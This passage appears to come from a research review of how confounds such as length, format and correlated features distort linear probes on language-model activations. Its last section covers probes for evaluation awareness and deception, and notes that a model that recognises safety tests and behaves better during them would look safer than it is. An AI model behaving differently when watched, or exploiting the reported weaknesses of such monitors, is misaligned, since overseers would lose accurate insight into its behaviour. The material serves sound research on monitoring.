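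The rule worked better when another kind of probe was added to the candidates. This probe removes from the activations the average difference between the two nuisance values within each class, then applies logistic regression. The rule always selected a probe of this kind, and sensitivity fell to 0.34 on restaurant reviews and 0.03 on biographies.

Resampling the training data to remove the correlation can work even better than erasing the nuisance. In one training sample of restaurant reviews, at 90% agreement, an ordinary logistic probe had a sensitivity of 0.83 and the nuisance-erased probe had 0.34. At 50% agreement, the ordinary probe's sensitivity was 0.13. But resampling requires enough texts that break the correlation, and all of these methods require someone to name and label the nuisance first.

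### How far to trust the edits

Nuisance sensitivity is a reliable measure only if the edits are good. People had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models judged each edit, and Klein used only those that both accepted. As a baseline, "placebo" edits replaced neutral words with synonyms. They changed the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

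The judges caught most gross errors but missed most changes to minor facts. Klein planted known mistakes in edits that both judges had accepted. The judges then accepted at most 10% of the edits when the mistake was a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled text, up to 18% when it made an opinion stronger or weaker, and 52% to 88% when it changed a minor fact.

The negation edits are the least reliable. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits, and one rated 12% of them as wrong and the other 22%, for example because the edit had changed the opinion or a fact. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the criticism stronger, which could explain why removing negations still changed scores after decorrelated training. The small sensitivities for negation are therefore hard to interpret.

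The restaurant data showed the largest effect but had the fewest accepted edits. Only 86 of 210 passed both judges, compared with 1,451 of 1,561 for biographies. Across both models, the sensitivity of near-best restaurant probes ranged from 0.26 to 0.89 with the accepted edits and from 0.41 to 1.15 with all edits. The probes ranked in much the same order either way, so the finding that equally accurate probes differ in sensitivity is more secure than any particular sensitivity value.

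Klein left a fifth setting, toxic comments that mention Muslims or LGBTQ people, out of the main analysis because the judges rejected most of the edits. In one result that doesn't depend on the edits, the most accurate toxicity probes had conflict AUROCs below 0.5 at 90% agreement, which means they tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

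### When concept and nuisance overlap

The restaurant probes stayed somewhat sensitive to food even when trained on decorrelated data. As the earlier formula for difference-of-means probes implies, balancing the data doesn't remove the sensitivity that comes from overlap between the concept and nuisance directions. Klein found that the service and food directions had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. They may overlap because the model represents "the customer is pleased" in much the same way whatever the customer is pleased about.

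This overlap predicted the food sensitivity of the difference-of-means probes with an average error of 0.11. Logistic probes were much less sensitive to food because logistic regression can search for a direction that separates good from bad service without following food, which the difference-of-means method cannot do.

Klein also tested the effects of the training correlation and the overlap separately, using artificial activations of the form Tu + Nv + noise, where u and v are the two directions. When the directions were perpendicular, sensitivity rose from about 0 at 50% agreement to about 0.75 at 90%, where the formula gives 0.8 for a difference-of-means probe. When the training data were balanced, sensitivity rose by between 0.83 and 0.87 as the overlap increased, but the AUROC of ordinary probes changed by at most 0.03, so accuracy is almost no help in detecting overlap.

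### Which of two features a probe follows

If two features are perfectly correlated in the training data, the labels can't determine which one the probe will follow. Experiments published in August 2026 measured which one it followed for pairs drawn from 37 binary features, including language, sentence complexity, harmful advice and lying. For example, if the training data contained only Spanish code and English prose, the test texts were Spanish prose and English code. There were 663 workable pairs, and each could be correlated in two directions, which made 1,326 contests between features. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, with a probe on activations averaged over each passage.

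A single number for each feature, its *feature strength*, predicted most of the outcomes. As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts how strongly the probe will follow one over the other on the test texts. Strengths estimated without data from a given pair correctly predicted which of the two features would dominate 96.5% of the time for probes, and 92.4% of the time when the model itself was fine-tuned on the task. For probes, the ranking of features was almost the same in four other models.

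The strongest features included the language of the text and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, and lying ranked near the bottom at every layer. Another test used passages in which the losing features were more extreme, for instance with every sentence an outrageous lie. This changed the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests.

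Feature strength for probes closely followed the mean activation difference, the distance between a model's average activations with and without the feature. The algebra is short. Let u be this difference for the concept and v for the nuisance. When the two always occur together, the difference-of-means probe is u + v. A text with the concept but without the nuisance lies at (u − v)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score relative to the midpoint is

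(u + v)·(u − v)/2 = (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/2.

The overlap terms cancel, and the probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. Holstege and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way, since a feature that moves the activations further also adds more variance.

A probe can still follow the nuisance instead of the concept when the correlation between them is weaker. If the two agree in a share ρ of the training texts, the difference-of-means probe becomes u + (2ρ − 1)v, where u and v are the shifts in the activations due to the concept and the nuisance. If v is perpendicular to u and twice as long, the probe follows the nuisance on conflicting texts whenever ρ is above 62.5%.

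When one of the two missing combinations was added to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature, classifiers handled the other correctly in 69% of cases. They failed systematically when the difference in strength between the features was large, and most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. Adding only one of the missing combinations may therefore not be enough for a deception probe.

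The results call for caution because AI agents did most of the work and the author did not review the code in detail. The author gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The biggest worry is the data, because one language model wrote most of the passages, another checked their labels, and the author only spot-checked them.

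"Lying" in these experiments also meant a passage another model had written to contain a false claim. Activations may differ more when the model being probed is itself trying to deceive someone. Length was not among the 37 features, so the experiments don't directly show whether lying would beat it. But differences in length between the training passages predicted which feature won only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%.

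### The angle between concept and shortcut

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) proposes using the absolute cosine between the weights of two probes as a warning sign. One probe predicts the concept and the other predicts the shortcut, a nuisance that makes the training task easy. Singh trained the models themselves on the planted correlations, which changed the activations too, so the results are only indirectly relevant to probes on frozen models.

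The models were versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters. In one experiment, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training texts had this shortcut, the probe's accuracy on normal reviews was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% without it. In another experiment, the prefix "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" indicated the label. Probes could detect the prefix almost perfectly, but the cosine was lower than for capitals, and the Gemma probe still reached 84.2% accuracy on normal reviews. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction becomes aligned with the concept's, and that its presence in the activations is not enough.

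The evidence for this is mixed. In the same experiments, Llama's accuracy with and without the shortcut differed by 30 percentage points for the speaker prefix. The difference was only 15 points for a third shortcut, based on word overlap between two sentences, although the two shortcuts had similarly low cosines. Singh also added a training penalty on the alignment. The penalty raised accuracy without the shortcut by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it helped, which is odd enough that the result needs replication.

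For a probe on a frozen model, a small cosine between the concept and nuisance directions doesn't rule out confounding. In Klein's artificial activations, these directions were perpendicular, but the probe's sensitivity was still about 0.75, solely because concept and nuisance were correlated in the training data. A large cosine between a concept probe and a nuisance probe can also be misleading. Suppose concept and nuisance move the activations equally far in perpendicular directions, and both probes are differences of means trained at 90% agreement. Each probe then gives the other property's direction 0.8 times the weight of its own, and the cosine between the probes is 0.98. The angle between the probes is evidence about the model only if both probes' training data are free of the correlation.

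### Do probes separate known concepts?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then repeated some so that positive sentiment correlated with science. They compared probes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, usually without labels. They measured how well a probe's score, or the best single autoencoder feature, correlated with each concept.

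In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the probes' results held steady up to a planted correlation of 0.5 and then declined. The probes did better than the autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9. Mueller and colleagues suggest that, with the best method, correlated concepts may be a concern only when the correlation is nearly complete.

This seems to contradict Klein, who found sensitivities of up to 0.54 on restaurant reviews at 70% agreement, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4. Much of the difference probably comes from using different measures. If the concept T and the nuisance N are unrelated in the test data, T + 0.5N still has a correlation of 0.89 with T, and T + 0.2N has one of 0.98. A probe can therefore pick up a good deal of the nuisance while its correlation with the concept hardly falls. The pairs of concepts also differ, since service and food sentiment are much more alike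 than sentiment and subject area.

Mueller and colleagues found a similar problem with correlational measures. Most autoencoder features predicted only one concept, but boosting the best feature for a concept often shifted other concepts too. On average, the effect on the intended concept was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the sum of the effects on the values of the other concepts. That sum covers seven to nine values, so a typical side effect was smaller than the intended effect.

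### How strong the correlations are in practice

Experiments with planted correlations show how a probe responds to a given level of agreement, but not what level a real probing dataset has. The natural rates in Klein's data ranged from 49% to 88%. Some of the lie-detection datasets described earlier had 100%, because the system prompt alone revealed the label. A length-only classifier can estimate the level for length, but there is no such estimate for a nuisance property that nobody has labelled, and several of these properties may predict the same label at once. The birth and career years that Takagi and colleagues studied were entangled without a planted correlation.

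Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to estimate how much natural correlations contribute to probes for 148 kinds of object in an image model. For each kind of object, such as horses, they first trained an ordinary probe and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without horses. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse, but probes trained this way detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the two probes was 0.62.

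Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. But their method may overstate this, because it selects the false positives for their high scores on the first probe. The second probe would therefore partly recover the first one's direction even if that direction represented only the concept. Some false positives may also share real features of the concept, such as a cow's four legs and hooves. The experiment shows that a probe can detect an object fairly well without having seen it in training, but it doesn't show how much of the ordinary probe's 81% depends on the background.

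## Experiments that edit the text and hold the rest fixed

Resampling works only with texts that already exist. If a dataset has no short lies, researchers can make some by turning short honest answers into lies, and compare the activations for the two versions. Such a rewrite, called a counterfactual edit, is meant to change only one chosen property of the text.

When researchers set the concept by hand, the source of the text no longer determines it. This removes every back-door path, including those through properties nobody has thought of. The average difference in activations between the two versions of each text then estimates the concept's effect without a regression or a list of confounders, but only if the edit changes nothing else.

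### Changing the gender of a Spanish noun

Amini and colleagues set out this approach in full for probing. They changed the grammatical gender of nouns in ordinary Spanish sentences:

- *El programador talentoso escribió el código.*
- *La programadora talentosa escribió el código.*

Both mean "The talented programmer wrote the code", but the programmer is a man in the first and a woman in the second. The article and the adjective have to agree with the noun, so they change too. The second *el* belongs to *código* and stays the same. An algorithm decides which words to change using the sentence's dependency tree, a diagram of the grammatical links between its words.

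In their causal graph, the writer's intended meaning influences the noun's gender, its lemma (dictionary form) and its context, which is everything else in the sentence. These three determine the text, and the text determines the activations. The back-door paths run from gender back to the meaning, then forward through the lemma or the context, so lemma and context together are a valid adjustment set.

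They are also the whole text apart from gender, and a corpus will almost never contain the same sentence in both genders. The edit supplies the missing one. Let h(g, ℓ, z) be the activations for gender g, lemma ℓ and context z. The naive estimator compares the sentences as they come:

naive = mean of h(masc, ℓ, z) over the masculine sentences − mean of h(fem, ℓ, z) over the feminine sentences.

The paired estimator uses both versions of all n sentences:

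paired = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(masc, ℓᵢ, zᵢ) − h(fem, ℓᵢ, zᵢ)].

The naive estimator is the difference of class means, which many studies use as a probe, so it also picks up anything else that differs between sentences about men and sentences about women. In the paired estimator, each lemma and context appears once with each gender, so their separate contributions cancel. For nouns in BERT, the two estimates had a cosine of 0.80 for gender and 0.96 for number (singular or plural), so the naive estimate was further from the paired one for gender. The paired estimates also agreed closely between two collections of Spanish text, while the naive ones varied more.

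Many Spanish nouns have only one gender. *Puente* (bridge) is always masculine, and replacing it with a feminine noun would change the lemma as well as the gender. This violates positivity, and editing can't solve the problem because there is no feminine version of the sentence. Amini and colleagues therefore used only nouns for people and animals, and treated pairs such as *padre* and *madre* (father and mother) as two forms of one hypothetical lemma meaning "parent".

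They then trained linear probes to predict gender from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models that handle Spanish. Some probes used activations at the noun, and others used activations at a token that summarises the sentence. The sentence-level probes were over 90% accurate on the original sentences but only about 60% accurate on a test set that included the edited ones. A probe unaffected by the edits would make the same prediction for both versions of a sentence and score exactly 50%, so these probes apparently responded very little to gender.

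A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled edits correct (76% of the gender edits and 70% of the number edits). The faulty edits are too few to explain the drop in accuracy. If half of the test sentences are edits, a probe that detected gender perfectly but misclassified every faulty edit would still be 88% accurate.

However, class balance may explain part of it. In the training and development data, 1,432 of the 1,770 nouns for people and animals were masculine. A probe that always answered "masculine" would be 81% accurate on sentences like these, but only 50% accurate once every noun appears in both genders. So the original 90% accuracy was less impressive than it looked, even before considering context.

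Probes retrained on original and edited sentences together did considerably better. But because of the imbalance, 81% of the feminine sentences in the combined data are edits, compared with 19% of the masculine ones. A probe could therefore predict gender from any trace that editing leaves, such as a wrong word ending or an odd meaning. For example, "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "The man gave birth to 6 babies". Amini and colleagues deliberately kept such sentences to separate grammatical gender from meaning.

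### A concept that survives the test

Probes for grammaticality do better in this kind of experiment. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, by Li and Kim, tested difference-of-means probes on 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Many of the sentences come in minimal pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The pairs make it possible to test the probes at the token just before the error, where a grammaticality probe should detect nothing, and these probes detected nothing beyond noise. From the first ungrammatical word onwards, the probes worked in every model, though much better in large models than in small ones.

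Minimal pairs don't separate grammaticality from string probability, because models usually give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. To separate them, Li and Kim retrained the probes on sentences selected by probability, which is resampling rather than editing. They then tested each probe on held-out sentences in which grammaticality and probability were still linked as usual.

| Condition | Grammatical training sentences | Ungrammatical training sentences | Change in accuracy, by model |
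|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Any | Any | – |
| Counter | Least probable 20% | Most probable 20% | −3.19 to +6.12 points |
| Favour | Most probable 20% | Least probable 20% | −2.61 to +1.53 points |

A probe that detected only probability would learn from the Counter sentences to label improbable sentences grammatical, and its accuracy on the test sentences would fall below 50%. Accuracy came nowhere near falling that far, and strengthening the link between probability and grammaticality in the Favour condition barely raised it. Longer sentences tend to be less probable, so the two conditions probably also pushed sentence length in opposite directions. If so, length can't have mattered much either.

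Probability may have some effect. The largest loss of accuracy in any model was 3.19 points, and some models improved. The successful probes in five of the strongest models averaged 66.6% accuracy on English, so a loss of 3.19 points would be about a fifth of their margin over chance.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probes detect how acceptable a sentence seems in general, which depends on plausibility as well as grammar. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost only 1.06 points on average when tested on implausible ones. Of the grammaticality probes, 55.9% had some success at predicting other kinds of grammatical error, and 11.2% had some success at predicting other properties, such as truth or plausibility. Removing the directions for these other properties from the probes barely affected their accuracy on grammar, but removing the average direction of other grammaticality probes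 reduced it to chance. So these probes mainly track grammaticality and, to a small extent, general acceptability.

### Templates, rules and language models as editors

The most controlled edits use templates. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which differ in only one content word. Both are affirmative, so the false sentence isn't made longer by an added "not". Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels the topic and most of the wording. However, the true sentence is probably also the more likely string, so truth can still be confounded with string probability even when a template controls length.

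Templates can also create a confound by producing text that people rarely write. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial adjectives into fixed sentences and measured how models classified the sentiment. Most of the models they fine-tuned mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the sentences were about White people than when they were about other groups. The researchers suspect that this isn't a real bias. American texts often mention a person's race when the person isn't White and leave it unstated otherwise, so changing "Black president" to "White president" changes the race but also makes the phrase less natural.

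Results from templates may not apply to ordinary text either. Amini and colleagues repeated their paired estimate on 2,740 templated pairs, and it pointed in a quite different direction from the estimates based on natural sentences.

Editing natural text avoids this problem, but the edits are harder to get right. The next table compares the Spanish gender edits with the edits Klein used to measure nuisance sensitivity. The native speaker judged the Spanish edits, and Klein's two language models judged the others.

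| Property changed | Editor | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of the person in a biography | Language model | 93% |
| Gender of a Spanish noun | Rules | 76% |
| First-person wording in a product review | Language model | 68% |
| Negation in a product review | Language model | 58% |
| Opinion of the food in a restaurant review | People | 41% |
| Religious or sexual identity in an online comment | Rules | 13% or 29%, depending on direction |

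How well an edit holds the rest of the text fixed seems to depend more on the property being changed than on the editor. A biography expresses gender through pronouns, a first name and a few nouns, which are easy to swap. But replacing the group named in a comment often changes what the comment claims. For example, changing "gay" to "straight" in "the baker discriminated against the gay couple" makes the sentence describe a different event.

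These rates depend on how strict the judges were as well as how good the edits were. Crowd workers had separately labelled the opinions in the restaurant reviews. By their labels, 83% of the edits in Klein's sample changed the intended opinion, even though Klein had deliberately over-represented failed edits. The two judges rejected half of these successful edits, partly for awkward wording or other changes in meaning. The human editors were therefore much better than the 41% rate suggests.

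Automatic checks can catch some side effects. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) accepts a rewrite only if its word count is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. This prevents extreme changes in length, but if edits in one direction usually added 20 words to a 100-word text, all of them could still pass. In the study's mathematics problems, only one sentence, a statement of opinion, contains the property to be changed, so the researchers replace or delete that sentence and leave the rest alone.

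Even a correct edit changes the wording as well as the concept, and a change in wording alone can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the gender swaps would have looked like evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

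They therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the tokens. For one type of question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14%.

The average change in a probe's score is less vulnerable to this problem, because random effects of wording tend to cancel out. Klein's restaurant results include Qwen probes trained on data in which opinions of food and service were unrelated. Edits to the food opinion moved a typical probe's service score by 0.25 of the class gap if the direction of the change is ignored, but by only 0.07 if opposite changes cancel. The placebo edits moved it by 0.06, but they changed much less text, so we can't tell from them how much of the 0.25 was due to rewording.

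### Rewriting twice

Side effects don't cancel if they are always in the same direction. For example, language models tend to correct spelling mistakes when asked to change something else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE* by rewriting each text twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, but it also applies to probes because they give each text a score too.

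Let s(x) be the score of text x, R₁(x) a rewrite that gives the text the concept, and R₀(x) a rewrite that removes it. For a text that has the concept, the obvious estimate compares the original with its rewrite:

s(x) − s(R₀(x)).

Double rewriting adds the concept back and compares the two rewrites:

s(R₁(R₀(x))) − s(R₀(x)).

For a text without the concept, the estimate is s(R₁(x)) − s(R₀(R₁(x))). Averaging over all texts gives the concept's effect.

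Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on a property that shouldn't affect a film review's score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, so comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the other estimates became increasingly wrong.

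They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, using 9,374 reviews in which they varied the correlation between length and positive sentiment. The effect estimated by comparing long reviews with short ones depended heavily on this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted downwards as the correlation rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

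Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and they must add to the score separately from the concept. The second assumption holds only approximately for a linear probe, because the probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, but the model doesn't compute those activations by adding up separate properties of the text.

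Length can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose a rewriting model adds 20 tokens whenever it turns an honest answer into a lie, and removes 20 whenever it does the opposite. The lie is then 20 tokens longer than the honest version in every pair of rewrites, so double rewriting leaves the whole length effect in the estimate.

### Making edits that match in length

To keep length fixed, researchers can replace a true statement with a false one that has the same number of tokens under the probed model's tokenizer. If the first attempt doesn't match, they can generate several rewrites and keep one that does. The change should also leave later words at the same positions, because position affects activations.

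*What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, shows that even large edits can be closely matched for length. In one sample, adding supporting evidence lengthened the input by about 57 tokens on average, and deleting unhelpful material shortened it by about 451. The study's control edits therefore replace text with other material of equal length in the same position. Matched prompts differ in length by less than 0.2 tokens on average.

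A length-matched edit shows whether the probe's score responds to the concept. To test whether the score also responds to length, a second edit keeps the concept fixed and adds neutral material to both the lie and the honest answer. Together, the two edits produce all four combinations of concept and length for each text, which guarantees positivity.

Neutral material is hard to find. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewriting method to study what reward models prefer. In one of its examples of added length, a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, but the rewrite also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, and weakens "improves" to "may experience". A change in score could be due to any of these.

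For some concepts, such as verbosity, no length-matched edit exists. A text can't become wordier without becoming longer if the kind of content stays the same. For other concepts, matching the length can change the concept being tested. If a convincing lie needs invented details, cutting it to the length of a plain honest answer may leave a bare denial. The experiment then estimates the effect of bare denials, which may not be the lies the probe has to detect. Padding the honest answer with true details avoids this problem but makes the answer unusually elaborate.

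An alternative is to let length change. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates texts from an explicit causal graph. To change a concept, it holds the random inputs fixed and recalculates every concept that depends on the changed one, and then a language model writes the new text. Applied to lying, this method would produce longer lies wherever lying makes a text longer. It would therefore estimate the total effect of lying, including the part that comes through length, which a length-matched edit leaves out.

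### The probe's score and the model's answer

A good set of edits shows which properties of a text change a probe's score, but not whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. An edit changes the activations in many directions at once, and the model's output may depend on any of them.

Amini and colleagues edited the gender of nouns in text and found that RoBERTa gave "beautiful" a higher probability when the noun was feminine and "rational" a higher probability when it was masculine. Gender in the text therefore affects the model's predictions, but the effect may not depend on the direction that a gender probe finds.

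A probe can also respond to a property that has little effect on the model's answer. Klein's surgeon-or-nurse probes became sensitive to gender when their training biographies linked it to occupation. Yang and colleagues swapped gender in biographies from the same collection and asked two Qwen3 models directly whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, compared with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. The models and occupations differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the correlation that made Klein's probes sensitive to gender was in the probes' training data, so it had no influence on the frozen model.

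## Tests of probes for evaluation awareness and deception

If a model recognises safety tests and behaves better during them, the results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. Researchers therefore train probes for *evaluation awareness*, hoping to detect from the activations whether the model takes its prompt for a test. They also train deception probes to catch a model that is lying when its text looks sincere.

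Evaluation awareness and deception are states of the model that nobody can label directly, so researchers label the situation instead. They treat benchmark questions as tests and chat logs as ordinary use, or they tell a model to lie in one set of prompts and to be honest in another. Anything else that differs between the two situations then correlates with the label. Lying was also one of the weakest features in the contests between correlated features, so a deception probe could easily detect a correlated feature instead.

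### Test context or benchmark format?

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova separated a prompt's context (test or ordinary use) from its format (structured or free-form). The usual training data contain only benchmark questions, which are structured tests, and people's first messages to a chatbot, which are free-form ordinary use. To add the two missing combinations, Devbunova had a language model rewrite the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and used opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues, as free-form tests.

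The benchmark questions and chat messages originally differed in length, so Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length bins and sampled an equal number of chat messages from each bin, leaving 1,076 questions and 1,076 messages. Devbunova then applied a logistic probe to the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many prompts the probe classified as tests at one layer. Results at other layers were similar.

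| Prompts | Context | Format | Trained on the usual two kinds | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | Use | Free | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | Use | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MuTual lines | Test | Free | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe's classifications follow the format almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, since the two training classes had matching lengths. Formal language can't either, because the probe classified almost none of the chat messages as tests after they were rewritten in an academic tone with their structure unchanged. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites came with answers already filled in, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests until Devbunova removed these answers.

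On one interpretation, the standard probe is correct. A request rewritten as a question with four options looks like a test, and a model could reasonably infer that it is one. The label "use" describes where the content came from, which the model can't see. The probe might then be detecting the context that the model infers from the format. The experiment can't distinguish this from a probe that responds to format alone, but it does show that high accuracy on the usual data is no evidence of anything beyond sensitivity to format.

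The same reasoning makes the 100% in the last column suspicious. The opening line of a dialogue presumably contains little to indicate a test, so the probe trained on all four kinds may have identified the MuTual lines by some other property. Dataset source is still correlated with context. All the free-form tests came from MuTual, and all the free-form use came from one collection of chats. Among the structured prompts, the tests were original benchmark questions and the others were rewrites by a language model. The probe was tested on a random fifth of the same four datasets.

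Length was no longer controlled either, because Devbunova had matched it only between the benchmark questions and the chat messages. The MuTual lines were shorter than the chat messages, and the real benchmark questions were slightly shorter than the rewrites, so the test prompts were shorter within each format.

A linear probe with thousands of dimensions can usually separate four distinct kinds of text into any two groups. A quick check would be to train it on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and chat messages in one class and the remaining two kinds in the second. If accuracy were just as high, the 7.2% and the 100% would be weak evidence that the probe had learned context. It would be better to test the probe on a conversational benchmark and a chat log, neither of which was in its training data.

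### One concept, 36 wordings

To avoid confounding by dataset source, researchers can use the same tasks in both classes and change only the text that presents each task as a test or as ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 such pairs of texts and argues that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features because the pairs are matched in style, length and topic. Researchers still have to choose the wording, and Noël (2026) measured how much that choice matters in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*.

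Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each test introduction with each ordinary-use one. All 36 pairs used the same task text, and each pair gave a difference-of-means probe. A probe's score for a model is how far its AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer, on a separate set of 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". Earlier studies had reported this score as a measure of how aware each model is of being tested. One found that the score rises with model size, and another found the opposite.

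Noël's three featured combinations share an introduction about a trial monitored by an oversight team. They differ only in the introduction for ordinary use, yet the correlation between score and (log) model size runs from strongly positive to strongly negative in four Qwen2.5 models:

| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
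| A production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlations look more dramatic than the underlying scores. The +0.94 corresponds to a rise in AUROC from 0.67 to 0.72, and the −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model. Four models are also very few for a correlation. Still, the slopes aren't just an artifact of the 400 prompts Noël used, because slopes calculated from one half of the prompts correlated at 0.78 with slopes from the other half. The correlations for all 36 combinations, 21 positive and 15 negative, span a range that includes both published results.

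Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. This could partly be because the four models, all from one family, really are about equally aware of tests. But the ranking of the models also changed with the introductions. The usual design, with one pair of introductions, had a reliability of 0.018, compared with the conventional standard of 0.8. Because the rankings changed, unlimited test prompts would raise reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited introductions would raise it to 0.54. The exact figures don't carry over to other model families, though reliability was no higher than 0.263 in the two others that Noël tested.

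The probes disagree because their directions depend largely on which introductions were used to train them. About 27% of a typical direction's squared length was common to all 36 combinations of introductions, 40% was specific to the test introduction and 32% to the ordinary-use introduction. A probe that contrasts an oversight trial with a private chat therefore also picks up whatever else differs between those two scenes. Given these shares, averaging all 36 directions would raise the common part to about 70% of the squared length. Even the common part could include a confound, such as vocabulary about grading that all the test introductions share.

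Of the 400 test prompts, those labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for one that used only length. Wording and format are therefore much more serious confounders here than length.

To see how well a meaningless probe would do on these prompts, Noël adapted the idea of control tasks to a difference-of-means probe. One of the earlier studies had built its probe from 204 pairs of prompts, by averaging the difference in activations within each pair. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

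d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1.

The random signs cancel whatever the pairs have in common. These content-free probes still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and the prompt layout. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free probes averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. This is partly because the score is calculated at the best layer without regard to sign, so its chance level is above zero. The two classes of prompt also differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction will usually separate them a little.

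Some of the earlier work held up. One study had found a correlation of +0.60 between score and model size across 15 models, which dropped only to +0.56 when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer. However, Noël could not run the content-free control on those models, and the result is still based on a single choice of wording.

Probes built from contrasting prompts have also failed to predict a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict when a model would emit a specific marker. Four probes built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks. One reached 0.931 on one benchmark, but all four were below chance on a set of real chats. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661.

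### Honest answers that deception probes flag

Two linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released in 2025 are now standard in tests of deception probes. Both read activations from Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive about simple facts, and the other on role plays in which a character has a reason to lie. Probes of this kind have AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on the original tests, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but they partly respond to scenarios that are *about* deception.

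Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, built stress tests for these two probes. In each test the model produces text that is false or sounds deceptive, but it isn't trying to fool anyone. For example, it plays a game of "wrong answers only", or an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". Every answer counts as honest, so every alarm is a false positive:

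| Task | Answers flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements, reciting a scripted lie | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie into Spanish | Below 36% |

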